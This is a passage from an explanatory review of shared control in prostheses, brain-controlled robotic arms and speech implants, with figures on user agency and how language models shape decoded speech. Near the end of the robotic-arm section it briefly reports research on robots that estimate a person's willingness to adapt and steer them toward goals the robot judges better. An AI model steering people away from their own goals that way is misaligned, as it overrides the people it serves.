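| | Response time | 0.55 seconds | 0.56 seconds |
| Holding a ball (six intact people) | Longest hold | 54 seconds | 78 seconds |
| | Response time | 0.46 seconds | 0.40 seconds |
| Holding a fragile object (four amputees) | Length of hold | 7.8 seconds | 51.6 seconds |
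| | Grip force | 14.9 newtons | 9.7 newtons |
| | Response time | 0.74 seconds | 0.62 seconds |

The gains in grip are large, especially for the amputees. The evidence on mental load is less impressive. One reviewer called it weak because the intact participants holding the ball responded only 0.06 seconds faster. Trout's team replied that people need about 0.25 seconds to respond when they are doing nothing else, so the task added about 0.21 seconds and shared control removed 29% of that. For the amputees, it removed 24% of the added time. This is a fair way to present the result, but there was no such gain when people moved the fragile object.

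Another reviewer objected that the paper generalised from four amputees, only two of whom normally used a muscle-controlled prosthesis. The team softened its claims and added a test in which one amputee mimed drinking from a disposable cup, succeeding on four of six attempts with shared control and on none without it. WBHM's *Amputees often feel disconnected from their bionic hands* quotes Trout as saying that participants could grasp a cup "very reliably", which is too strong for four successes in six attempts.

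### What the user can't see

The same reviewer raised a problem that matters more for long-term control. People normally learn from each grasp how to make the next one. With shared control, they also have to account for a "hidden" variable, the machine's contribution, which changes with the object's position. If a grasp goes wrong, the user may not know whether the error came from their own command or the machine's.

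Trout and colleagues accepted that this could impede learning, though they thought a lighter mental load was more likely to help. Their experiments were too short to tell. People's performance with shared control did not change between the first and second blocks of trials, but with muscle signals alone they got better at moving the fragile object. Some of the advantage of shared control might therefore disappear with practice.

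The team emphasises in its replies to reviewers that the user is always in control, but writes in the manuscript that "neither the machine nor human is entirely in control". The second description seems more accurate. The user decides how hard to squeeze, because the machine is designed to stop at the lightest contact, but the machine can start moving a finger without a command. If someone put an open hand around a cup without wanting to touch it, the fingers would move towards the cup, and the person would have to make an effort to keep them open. The team considers this rare. A reviewer pointed out that the same tendency could interfere with delicate work such as screwing on a bottle cap.

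In the tasks Trout's team measured, people always wanted to grasp the object, so the assumption built into the machine that they did was always right. A hidden-goal test would ask them, on a random half of the trials, to surround the object without touching it. It should also vary the force required, because a hand that made every grip gentler would do well with fragile objects whatever its user wanted. People dropped the ball less often with the same settings, which is some evidence that the hand did more than soften every grip, but nobody had to squeeze firmly on one trial and gently on the next.

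### The speed of a limb that moves by itself

A more autonomous limb might choose and carry out whole movements. In *Movement speed of an autonomous prosthetic limb shapes embodiment*, Hapuarachchi, Inoue and colleagues (2026) used virtual reality to test how such a limb would feel. Nineteen male students saw a virtual body with a robotic left forearm. A brace kept their real elbow straight while they moved their upper arm towards a sphere. Once the elbow was close enough for the hand to reach the sphere, the robotic forearm automatically bent towards it.

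The researchers varied how long the forearm took to move, from an eighth of a second to four seconds. After each block of 15 reaches, participants rated whether the movements seemed to be their own and whether the arm felt like theirs. Both ratings were highest when the movement took one second, and significantly higher than at either extreme. They were also higher at half a second than at the extremes. The fastest movement caused the most discomfort.

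Hapuarachchi and colleagues suggest that one second felt best because people often take about that long to reach for something. If so, an autonomous limb can seem more like the user's own if it imitates human timing. The students' part was much the same at every speed. They brought the elbow near the target and made small corrections with the upper arm, while the software decided when the forearm bent and where it went. Timing therefore changed how much agency they felt but gave them no more choice of target.

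The experiment leaves out much of what it is like to wear a prosthesis, since a virtual arm has no weight and doesn't pull on the body. Each feeling was also measured with a single question. The students could always see the target and wanted to reach it, so they could predict what the arm would do. The researchers note that in earlier studies where another person controlled a virtual limb, predictable movements made people feel more ownership and agency. An arm that reached for something its user did not want might quickly stop feeling like part of the body, but the experiment didn't test this.

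### What embodiment is evidence for

The cases differ much more in who controlled the movement than in whether the limb could feel like the user's own.

| Device | Goal | Start | Execution | Stopping | Feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden hand in a natural position, participant tapping (Kalckert and Ehrsson) | Researchers | Participant | Participant's finger, through a rod | Participant | Strong ownership and agency |
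| Wooden hand in a natural position, participant relaxed (Kalckert and Ehrsson) | Researchers | Experimenter | Experimenter | Experimenter | Ownership without agency |
| Virtual hand with vibration (Marasco and colleagues) | Researchers, using a picture | User | Software that followed muscle signals | User | A sense of agency, according to the researchers |
| Hand with fingertip sensors (Trout and colleagues) | Researchers | User, or the machine near an object | Machine until contact, then mainly the user | User, by opening the hand | Less mental load in two of three tasks |
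| Autonomous virtual forearm (Hapuarachchi and colleagues) | Researchers, using a sphere | Software, once the elbow was close enough | Software, with small corrections by the user | Not tested | Ownership and agency highest at one second |

Embodiment may be a sign that someone is comfortable with a prosthesis and likely to keep it. A systematic review, *XR Serious Games for Phantom Limb Pain, Neurofunctional Recovery, and Prosthetic Adoption*, cites research linking ownership to more use and less rejection. But wearing a prosthesis every day may also make people feel that it is theirs. *Talking with Your (Artificial) Hands* found little evidence in the existing literature that embodiment relates to everyday behaviour.

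Even long hours of wear are weak evidence of control. Eleven of the 32 one-handed people in Maimon-Mor and Makin's study wore a prosthesis for more than eight hours a day, and seven of those eleven wore a cosmetic one, which is made to look like a hand rather than to grip. Those seven may have valued its appearance or used it to steady things.

The evidence links skill more to useful feedback and finer control than to a feeling of ownership. Marasco's participants improved when they could feel how far the hand had closed, and Trout's participants improved when the machine made their grip more precise. Such improvements might also lead fewer people to give up their prostheses. John Downey, a prosthetics researcher at the University of Chicago who was not involved in Trout's study, told WBHM that grasp force is one of the things the field struggles with most. WBHM reports that problems like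 this lead many amputees to stop using their bionic hands.

The feeling of owning a hand is a poor guide to whether a person controls it. Kalckert and Ehrsson's participants felt that the wooden hand was theirs even when the experimenter moved it, but their feeling of agency depended on who moved it. An autonomous prosthesis with natural timing could make the feeling of agency less reliable too, because it might produce both feelings while choosing the movement itself.

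## Robotic arms that share control with a paralysed user

A person who cannot move their arms needs a robotic arm to make the whole reach, whereas someone with a prosthetic hand can usually move it to an object with their own arm. The brain signals that steer the robotic arm change as its hand nears an object, so the user often has the least control when the movement must be most precise. Engineers have tried to solve this with *shared control*, in which the arm follows a combination of the user's command and one computed by the machine.

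Under shared control, the user controls less of the movement but doesn't necessarily have less influence over the outcome. How much the outcome still depends on what they want is largely determined by where the machine gets its goal.

### Blending two commands

*Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance* (Downey, Weiss and colleagues, 2016) gives the clearest account of the mechanism. The study involved two paralysed people with brain implants. One was a 54-year-old woman who had once controlled ten separate movements of a robotic arm. Her implant's signal had weakened over 31 months, and she could now control only four. The other was a 28-year-old man whose electrodes lay in regions behind the motor cortex, including the one that processes touch, and he controlled the arm unreliably.

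A decoder turned their brain activity into a speed in each of three directions, plus a command to open or close the hand. A camera watched the table, and software compared what it saw with a library of known objects. For each object, the researchers had chosen hand positions that would give a firm grip. An imaginary cone extended 25 centimetres from each position along the best line of approach. A reach then went as follows:

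1. Outside the cone, the user alone decided where the hand went.
2. When the hand entered the cone, the software assumed that the user wanted to grasp the object. It blended its own steering with the user's, held the hand open and ignored commands to close it.
3. At the grasp position, the hand closed only if the user told it to.
4. Once the hand held the object, the user decided where to take it. The software filtered out brief signals to let go, so that the object would not fall by accident.

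The blending in the second step follows a simple rule:

C = (1 − α)R + αB

Here C is the velocity the arm carries out, R is the velocity the robot's software wants, and B is the velocity decoded from the user's brain. The user's weight, α, depends on how far the hand still has to go:

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−11.6D + 6.9))

D is 1 at the far end of the cone and 0 at the grasp position. Halfway along, the exponent is −5.8 + 6.9 = 1.1. Since e^1.1 is about 3, α is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25.

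| Distance left | D | User's weight | Robot's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 12.5 cm | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0 cm | 0 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

The handover is quite abrupt. The two weights are equal about 15 centimetres from the grasp position, and by 6 centimetres the user's has fallen below 0.02.

### Whether the user could pull away

Downey and colleagues write that users could override the software's help by moving the arm away from the object if it had incorrectly inferred what they wanted. One of their videos shows the man doing this after the software selected the wrong object.

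Under the formula, this could work only in the outer part of the cone. Suppose the software commands the hand to move towards a cube at 10 centimetres per second, and the user tries to pull it straight back at the same speed. At the far end of the cone, the hand retreats at almost full speed. Halfway along, it still advances at 5 centimetres per second, and the user would have to pull back at three times the software's speed to hold it still.

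At the grasp position, the robot has reached its target, so its own command should be close to zero. But the user's command is still scaled to a thousandth of its normal value, so an attempt to move at 10 centimetres per second would move the hand at a tenth of a millimetre per second. Because the narrow end of the cone is as wide as the object, moving sideways out of the cone from the middle of a 7.5-centimetre cube would take more than six minutes, even if the robot did nothing to pull the hand back.

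The user could not stop the hand by doing nothing, either. If the user's command is zero halfway along the cone, the hand still approaches at three-quarters of the speed the robot commands.

The user still decided whether to grasp an object, because the hand would not close without a command. Someone stuck at the wrong object could refuse to grasp it, or could pick it up and put it down elsewhere. So the claim that users could always override the help is true of the grasp but not of the approach. Some earlier systems gave users less control. Downey and colleagues describe one that took over completely when the hand came near an object and gave the person no way to abort the grasp.

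### A smaller share and a better result

In the main test, the participants had to pick up a cube and place it on a box within two minutes. The researchers mixed blocks of trials with and without help and did not tell the participants which blocks had help. The woman succeeded on 78% of trials with help and 22% without. The man succeeded on 46% with help and never without it. On a scale from 1 (easiest) to 10, the woman rated the difficulty 4.1 with help and 7.7 without, and the man rated it 4.4 and 8.1.

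Most of the benefit came before the grasp. In the woman's successful trials, the robotic hand typically travelled 0.70 metres with help and 2.04 metres without it before the first attempt to grip the cube. After the grasp, when she steered alone in both conditions, the distances were much more similar.

There was only one cube on the table, so the software could hardly be wrong about the goal. The man later did a harder, hidden-goal test with two cubes 10 centimetres apart. The researchers told him which one to lift but did not tell the robot.

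| Result | With help | Without help |
|---|---|---|
| Lifted the right cube | 22 | 11 |
| Lifted the wrong cube | 1 | 0 |
| Pushed the right cube out of reach | 1 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 0 | 5 |
| Total trials | 24 | 24 |

Downey and colleagues did not calculate a control score, but their counts let us estimate one. If each cube was the target about equally often, the score is the share of trials on which the participant lifted the right cube minus the share on which he lifted the wrong one. With help it is 22/24 − 1/24, or about 0.88. Without help it is 11/24 − 0, or about 0.46.

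The man's control over the result therefore nearly doubled while his share of the movement fell. He steered the hand all the way when he had no help, but with help his commands had almost no effect over the last few centimetres. His median time on successful trials was 8.3 seconds with help and 26.3 without.

This was possible because he had no trouble choosing between the cubes. Without help he never lifted the wrong one, but he often knocked the right one away or ran out of time. The software took over the part he was bad at and left him to send the hand towards one cube or the other. It was not biased towards either cube, unlike the hypothetical arm that favoured a cup over a phone.

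The figures come from one man, and one wrong lift in 24 trials is too little evidence to show whether the software's help makes such mistakes more common. It easily could, because if a noisy signal moves the hand into the wrong cone, the software will guide it to the wrong cube.

Both participants noticed when the help was active, but neither said it interfered with what they were trying to do. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence about their sense of agency, because the researchers asked them to rate difficulty, not control, and on nearly every trial the software's help was directed at what they wanted to do.

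### An AI copilot for brain signals from the scalp

Help from a machine could matter even more with EEG, which is noisier than an implant but avoids surgery. Lee and colleagues (2025) tested such help at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*. Their "copilots" are AI systems that infer the user's goal and help them reach it. Three of the four participants had no impairment. The fourth, who was paralysed from the waist down, steered by trying to move his legs.

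The team also tested two other people with spinal cord injuries, but stopped after a day because it could not decode their attempted leg movements well enough. The results therefore come only from people whose brain signals suited the system, and they provide little evidence of how much it would help someone who cannot use their arms.

In Carle Illinois College of Medicine's *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis*, Sangjoon Lee, one of the researchers, says a copilot infers the user's goal from a video feed, the way the task works, the history of the user's control and the decoder's latest output. If a cursor has been drifting towards one of eight targets, for example, a copilot can treat that target as the likely goal even when the latest brain signal points elsewhere.

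In the cursor task, participants had to move the cursor to a target and hold it there for half a second. The paralysed man did almost four times better with the copilot, according to the bioengineer Eduardo Fernández in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis*.

The robotic arm worked over a table with four blocks and four crosses. An object detector searched the camera image for a "small cube" and a "cross". It could find every block and cross, but those search terms didn't specify which block the person was supposed to move or where. The person steered the arm horizontally. The arm automatically picked up a block when it came within 2.54 centimetres (an inch) of the block's centre, and put it down when it came that close to the centre of an available cross.

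Lee's team used two tasks with this arm. In the paired task, participants had to move one block to one cross, and the trial ended as soon as they put a block down anywhere. The paralysed man succeeded on none of 32 trials without the copilot and on 10 of 32 with it. The other three people together succeeded on 25 of 80 trials without it and 63 of 80 with it.

The man succeeded on ten of 32 trials, whereas a machine that moved a random block to a random cross would succeed on about two, or one in 16. Since the detector had no information about the assigned block or cross, most of the man's successes must have depended on his steering.

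In the sequence task, participants always had the copilot and moved all four blocks to assigned crosses in a set order. They could pick up a misplaced block and try again, so a mistake did not end the trial. The paralysed man did this task seven times. He took about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not complete the task without it, according to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025). Completing a sequence doesn't mean that the arm usually did what he wanted the first time. Being able to correct mistakes is a form of control, but it would be little use if the arm had spilled a hot drink.

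Fernández thinks the approach helps people "without taking control away from the user". That fairly describes the result in these tasks, but the user does lose control of the last inch and has to steer around any block they want to leave alone. On the man's first four sequences, the arm acted only if the block or cross also fitted the direction he was steering. Because of this extra condition, the arm twice failed to put a block down on a cross he had reached and once picked up the wrong block.

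### Why help can feel like control

In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015) tested whether people feel less in control when a machine carries out fewer of their commands. Seventeen students took part in the study, one of the dot experiments that Schreiner and colleagues described. The dot responded to each keypress after 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. On half of the trials, the computer ignored wrong turns once the dot was heading roughly towards its target, a square in one corner of the screen.

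| Delay | Keypresses ignored with help | Effect of help on speed | Effect of help on felt control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 31.5% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| 400 ms | 43.5% | Faster | Higher |
| 700 ms | 50.4% | Faster | Higher |

Only one student noticed that the computer was ignoring many of the keypresses. The help made students feel more in control only where it improved their performance. When Wen and colleagues modelled the ratings, they found that the help affected this feeling only through performance. The delay, however, made students feel less in control even after the researchers accounted for their worse performance.

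Wen and colleagues conclude that when people can't easily link each command to its effect, they judge their control mainly in retrospect, by how well they succeeded. Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018), in *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*, found the same tendency when success was a matter of luck. Participants steered a dot to a target that kept changing colour unpredictably, and the target's colour when the dot arrived decided whether the trial counted as a success. They reported more control after successes, although steering had felt much the same in successful and failed trials.

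The students and the computer had the same goal, so the students would have felt equally in control whether the computer was following their goal or its own. A student who secretly wanted to steer to another corner would have been unable to turn the dot away from the square. In Downey's two-cube task, by contrast, the machine's goal depended on the man's movements. Both kinds of help improve performance, so both may make people feel more in control, but only help that depends on the user's movements gives them more control over the result.

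Help from a robot can also reduce the user's feeling of agency. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) asked 24 people to guide a robotic arm to an object with a joystick. Much like Downey's, their software blended the joystick's direction with the direct route to the object, but the robot's share stayed fixed throughout each reach. As that share rose from 0 to 100%, the arm took a shorter path but people felt less agency.

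People's sense of agency tracked how much they controlled the arm more closely than how well the task went. The robot was already set to go to a particular object, so the larger its share of control, the less difference the person's steering made. People could still set the arm's speed with the joystick and stop it at any moment by letting go, but this was not enough to preserve their sense of agency.

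A joystick is precise and responds quickly, so people can see when an arm goes somewhere they didn't steer it. They could usually notice when the robot's share of control changed by 20 percentage points or more. Wen's students found it harder to link their keypresses to the dot's turns, at least at the longer delays, and nobody had told them about the help. The comparison fits Moore's view that people rely on whichever evidence is more reliable.

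If this is right, people who steer with noisy brain signals should respond more like Wen's students with the delayed dot. Evans's novices did so when they judged their control by watching the cursor. People who steer this way would also be the least likely to notice a machine steering toward a goal other than theirs, although Downey's participants did notice the machine's help.

| Device | Goal | Start | Execution | Stopping | Feeling |
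|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm with camera (Downey and colleagues) | Researchers, who did not tell the robot which of two cubes | User | User at a distance, almost entirely software near the cube | User at a distance; near the cube, only by refusing to grasp | Easier with help; agency not rated |
| Arm with copilot (Lee and colleagues) | Researchers | User | User, then software within 2.54 cm | User, until the automatic grasp | UCLA describes performance only |
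| Dot with secret help (Wen and colleagues) | Researchers | Program, since the dot moved by itself | Person, with software blocking errors | Nobody | More control with help at longer delays |
| Arm with joystick (Collier and colleagues) | Researchers, who told the robot | Person | Person and software, in fixed shares | Person, by releasing the joystick | Less agency as the robot's share rose |

### When people want less help

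Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) found in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* that people did not always want the help that made a task quicker, although engineers had tended to assume they would. Ten people with experience in robotics used joysticks to make a robotic arm pick up a block, a cup and a canteen with two kinds of help. One system, which used blending, did little until the hand was near an object. The other helped from the start, even when the goal was uncertain. It estimated the probability that each object was the goal and chose the movement that would save the most effort on average. If a cup and a phone both lay ahead, for example, it could move the hand forward at once and leave the choice between left and right until later.

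The active system was faster and needed less joystick movement, and people recognised that it was faster. But they felt less in control with it and tended to prefer the blending system, though the preference was not statistically significant. One person who had become quicker with the active system still disliked the feeling that it had "a mind of its own".

People who liked the active system let it control most of the movement and nudged it towards the right object, while those who preferred blending often pushed against the active system. The two systems differed less in whether the robot did what people wanted than in how much control people felt, so some people apparently got the movement they wanted without feeling that it was theirs.

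People's preference changed to the active system when Javdani's team gave them a harder task, positioning a fork over a chosen piece of food. The joystick could control only two directions of movement at a time, so people had to keep switching which two it controlled. The blending system helped for only 31% of the time, because it took an average of 29 seconds to identify the goal with enough confidence.

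People with disabilities may value control for its own sake. Collier and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Kim and colleagues in which people with spinal cord injuries used a robotic arm for three weeks, either steering it manually or letting it work by itself. Javdani and colleagues point out that the two methods took about the same time. The automatic arm took much less effort, but those who steered manually were more satisfied on average.

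How much control people want also depends on the stakes. In Yang and colleagues' survey on household robots, participants were happy to let a robot water plants or fetch the mail by itself, especially if they had programmed it. When the task was preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medicine, most wanted to steer the robot themselves and ranked the fully autonomous one last. That preference makes sense if steering makes mistakes less likely. But someone with an unreliable BCI might be safer letting the robot fetch the medicine by itself, provided they could check the label.

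One solution is to let people choose how much help they get. Collier's participants later received a dial that let them change the robot's share of control at any point in a reach. They turned it to nearly full automation on about a fifth of trials and turned the help off completely on only 5%. People evidently don't always choose the setting that gives them the strongest sense of agency. But on two-thirds of trials they never touched the dial during the reach, and on over half of all trials the setting stayed at or near the starting value of 50%. Whoever chose that value therefore strongly influenced how much people steered.

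### Goals that are not on the machine's list

All of these systems can help only with goals their designers have anticipated. Downey's software had a library of objects and grips, Lee's searched for cubes and crosses, and Javdani's chose among known objects. This limit matters more as users steer less, and the 2026 editorial *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities* describes a shift in that direction, from steering robots directly with brain signals towards specifying a goal and letting the robot plan the movements.

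If the user's goal is missing from the machine's list, the best outcome is that the machine does not intervene. Downey's arm would behave this way with an unfamiliar object on an empty table. The object would have no cone around it, so the user would steer without help.

The outcome is worse when the user's goal is close to an object in the library. Suppose a pen lies 5 centimetres in front of a cube, in the middle of the cone, and the library contains cubes but not pens. At the pen, D is 0.2 and the user's weight is 0.01. The software would carry the hand past the pen towards the cube and hold the hand open, so the user could not grab the pen. The same thing would happen to someone who wanted to push the cube aside. Downey and colleagues recognise this second problem and suggest letting users turn the help on and off with brain signals or an ordinary switch.

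Clearer brain signals would not solve the problem, and could make it worse for software that calculates probabilities. Suppose the software's list of possible goals contains only a cup and a phone, each with a probability of 0.5, and the user wants a saucer next to the cup. The user's first movement towards the saucer is nine times as likely from someone who wants the cup as from someone who wants the phone, so the software raises the probability of the cup to 0.9. A second, equally informative movement raises it to about 0.99. The saucer's probability starts at zero and stays there, however clearly the user steers towards it. This system would get an excellent score on a hidden-goal test that used only the cup and the phone.

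Designers could have the machine assign some probability to "none of these" and help less as that probability rises. They could also have the machine show its guess before acting on it. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* (Zeng, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes a system, tested on healthy volunteers, in which the user looks at an object on a screen and confirms the choice by imagining a movement. A rectangle then appears around the object before the arm starts to reach. This would show the user that the machine had mistaken the saucer for the cup, but it would not help them get the saucer.

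A longer list would help too, and engineers could easily extend Lee's detector to other objects because it takes written descriptions. But a person may want to drink from a cup, hand it to someone, or trap a spider under it, and recognising the cup is not enough to determine which of these many uses they intend.

Programming a robot with a whole task can be just as restrictive. In *Shared Control of Bimanual Robotic Limbs With a Brain-Machine Interface for Self-Feeding* (Handelman, Osborn and colleagues, 2022), a man with implants in both sides of his brain used two robotic arms to cut and eat a pastry. The robot followed a fixed series of steps and performed most of the task. The man could adjust up to four of the arms' twelve directions of movement and rotation at a time, within set limits. This let him control much of what matters in eating a pastry, namely where to cut it and how big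 a piece to take.

The robot also had to detect when he had finished adjusting. If he gave a command and then none for 1.1 seconds, it moved on to the next step. A person who stopped to reconsider would therefore have given the same signal as one who was satisfied. The researchers found that if they set such limits badly, steps ended before the knife or fork was in the right place.

Most of these systems are designed to follow the user's goal, but a robot can also be designed to change it. Javdani and colleagues describe work by Nikolaidis and colleagues on robots that estimate how willing a person is to adapt, then steer adaptable people towards goals they calculate to be better. A person who went along with this might be satisfied and report that the robot had done what they wanted. An experimenter would have to record the goal before the robot moved to detect the change, as Javdani's team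 did by asking people to name a piece of food aloud before they reached for it.

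## Speech implants and the language models that complete the words

The robotic arms could help only with goals on a fixed list. A speech implant also works from a list, but the list can hold 125,000 words. The software strongly favors some of these words over others, using a language model, a program that estimates how likely each word is to follow the ones before it. The language model corrects many of the decoder's mistakes, but it can also replace what a person meant with something more common.

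### From brain signals to a sentence

Casey Harrell has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses people, and few people can understand his speech. In 2023 surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speaking. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe how the system turns his attempts to speak into text:

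1. Harrell tries to say a sentence, and the electrodes record the activity of nearby neurons.
2. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates the probability of each of 39 English speech sounds, and of silence.
3. A language model combines these probabilities with what it has learned about English, and the likeliest words appear on a screen as he goes.
4. When he finishes, larger language models compare whole candidate sentences and choose one. This typically takes about two seconds.
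5. Harrell rates the sentence and can correct it. A computer can then speak it in a voice that resembles his own before the disease.

When Harrell copied sentences from a screen, the latest version got 99.2% of the words right. Researchers usually report the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct sentence. His was 0.8%. The review *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) lists a rate of 25.6% for an implant in 2021 with a vocabulary of 50 words, and 23.8% for one in 2023 with a vocabulary of 125,000.

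Harrell has also used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, with no researchers present. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute. By his own ratings, 53.3% were right the first time, 12.9% were right once he corrected them, 26.1% were mostly right, and the rest were wrong.

Harrell's sentences at home averaged about 11 words. At 99.2% accuracy, roughly 92% of sentences that long should be perfect, so the system did much worse in conversation than in the copying test. At home he was often tired, spoke faster, and used an older decoder for most of that time.

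The mistakes can be hard for a listener to spot. Harrell rated one sentence, "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", only "mostly correct". It is good English, and only Harrell could have known which part was wrong.

### One signal, two sentences

Engineers can decide how much weight the language model gets. A simple rule for scoring each candidate is:

score = P(signal) × P(language model)^λ

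P(signal) is the probability the decoder assigns to a word based on brain activity alone, and P(language model) is the probability the language model assigns to that word based on the rest of the sentence. The language model's weight is λ, so at λ = 0 it has no influence.

Suppose a woman with an implant tries to say "I want to sue my doctor", and the decoder is unsure of one vowel. It gives "sue" a probability of 0.8 and "see" 0.2. The language model gives "sue" 0.01, "see" 0.09, and the rest to words the signal has ruled out.

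| Weight (λ) | Score for "sue" | Score for "see" | Sentence on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | I want to sue my doctor |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.06 | I want to sue my doctor |
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.018 | I want to see my doctor |
| 2 | 0.00008 | 0.00162 | I want to see my doctor |

Her brain activity is the same in every row. The sentence changes when λ passes about 0.63.

A weight of 1 can make the system right more often while giving the woman less control. Suppose the decoder favours the wrong word one time in five, always by the same four-to-one margin, and she tries to say "see" nine times as often as "sue". At a weight of 0.5, the system writes whichever word the decoder favours, so it is right 80% of the time and her control score is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. At a weight of 1, it always writes "see", so it is right 90% of the time, but her control score is zero because she gets "see"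 whichever word she tries to say.

A clearer signal would give her back the choice. If the decoder favoured "sue" by 99 to 1, the system would write "sue" even at a weight of 1. The language model therefore takes away the most control when the signal is poor and the person wants to say something unusual.

### How much the language model contributes

In *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) tested different weights on real magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings, made with a scanner outside the head that detects the brain's magnetic fields. A volunteer listened to about 80 hours of audiobooks and other speech. The researchers then rearranged the MEG recordings of single words into 100 short sentences that a patient might need, such as requests for water, and had a decoder identify them. The decoder had a 92-word vocabulary and five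 recordings of each word.

| Weight of the language model | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 74.3% |
| 0.25 | 40.8% |
| 0.5 | 36.6% |
| 1 | 47.7% |
| 2 | 59.7% |

Without brain data, the language model had an error rate of 73.8%. The brain signal alone did about as poorly, but combining the two worked much better because they tended to supply different information. Brain activity helped most with verbs, and the language model helped most with small words such as "the".

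The instructions given to the language model also mattered. When the researchers told it that the speaker was a patient communicating needs, errors fell from 55.2% to 36.6%. That instruction would presumably help less if the patient wanted to talk about something else, such as football.

Other groups have published results with and without a language model. *Brain2Speech-Net* (2026) describes a system that turns implant signals directly into sound. Meta's Brain2Qwerty v2 decodes typing from MEG, and *Myovox* (Madishetty, 2026) summarises that system's results.

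| System | Without a language model | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Heard words, MEG (Jayalath and Parker Jones) | 74.3% | 36.6% |
| Typed sentences, MEG (Brain2Qwerty v2) | 55% | 43% with a simple model, 39% with a large one |
| Attempted speech, implant (*Brain2Speech-Net*) | 47.2% | 20.6–22.9%, using different decoders |

The error rates in different rows are not comparable because the tasks and vocabularies differ. Within each row, a language model removed between about a fifth and just over half of the errors. A decoder can also get most characters right from an implant's signals without an outside language model. *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity* (Khanday, 2026) reports one that got 23.8% of characters wrong, and many of its errors were misplaced breaks between words.

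The two contributions are getting harder to separate. *MAS-BIT* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a decoder built from three copies of one language model. The first drafts a sentence from the brain signals, the second drafts one from the probabilities of speech sounds, and the third compares both drafts with the signals and writes the final sentence. On public implant recordings, the decoder's error rate was 3.6–3.9% for Harrell and 6.9% for a woman with ALS. This design has no separate language-model weight that a user or engineer could turn down.

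### Typing without an implant

Meta's researchers recorded nine healthy volunteers in an MEG scanner for Brain2Qwerty v2. The average word error rate was 39%, and the best participant's was 22%, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*. InfoQ's *Meta's Noninvasive Brain–Computer Interface Brain2Qwerty Achieves 61% Accuracy* (2026) says other methods without implants get only 8% of words right.

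The volunteers memorised sentences they were shown and then typed them, so their brains were producing real finger movements. InfoQ's description of the system as decoding sentences "from thoughts" is therefore misleading. The results don't show that the system would work for someone who cannot move their fingers or who is making up a sentence.

The large language model reduced the share of wrong words but increased the share of wrong characters from 28% to 31%, probably because it sometimes replaced a misspelled word with a different real word. A reader can recognize "docror" as a mistake and guess what the person meant, but has no reason to suspect a mistake if the model changes it to "daughter".

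Part of the improvement came from extra information the model received from the brain recordings, rather than from its knowledge of English. When it received only the decoded characters, the model lowered the word error rate by about six percentage points, Madishetty reports.

### Words a person only imagines saying

Trying to speak is tiring for people who are partly paralysed. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) tested whether implants could decode sentences that people only imagined saying. Four people with electrodes in the motor cortex took part, and three of them tried decoding in real time.

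With a 50-word vocabulary, the error rates were 14%, 24% and 33%. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, they ranged from 26% to 54%. All three participants preferred inner speech to attempted speech because it took less effort and looked less conspicuous.

Inner speech makes it harder to control when the system starts. People often talk to themselves without wanting anyone to hear, and Kunz and colleagues found that an implant could pick up some of this private speech. In one task, two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, with no instruction to count in words. A decoder that could output only numbers produced higher numbers as the count went on. Because it would have produced numbers from any signal, the researchers also ran it on unrelated inner speech, and the numbers did not rise.

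The team also asked participants to think freely, for example about a favourite quotation from a film. The output was mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase, which a language model can produce even from noise. The researchers wisely chose not to publish the phrases, because they could not tell whether these reflected what anyone had been thinking.

Researchers tested two ways to keep a speech implant from decoding inner speech that the user didn't mean to share. The first was to train a decoder for attempted speech to treat inner speech as silence, which worked on recorded data. The second was to have the system ignore inner speech until the user silently said a keyword. In tests with one woman, the system correctly detected whether she had said it 98.75% of the time. The keyword gives users control over when decoding begins, but it can't ensure that the decoded words are their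 own.

### Bradford Smith and his chatbot

In all these systems, the language model is meant to recover words the person already has in mind. A chatbot can supply words the person never thought of. Bradford Smith, the third person to receive a Neuralink implant, has ALS and cannot speak. He types with the implant. Tangermann reports in *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies* that Smith has also used Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, to draft replies on the social media platform X. Smith explained, "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft."

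Smith decides whether to answer someone and whether to post the draft. Grok supplies the wording and may also supply the ideas, depending on how much Smith tells it first. If he types "say no, but kindly", only the phrasing comes from Grok. If he asks for a reply and approves the first one, any opinion or joke in it may also come from Grok.

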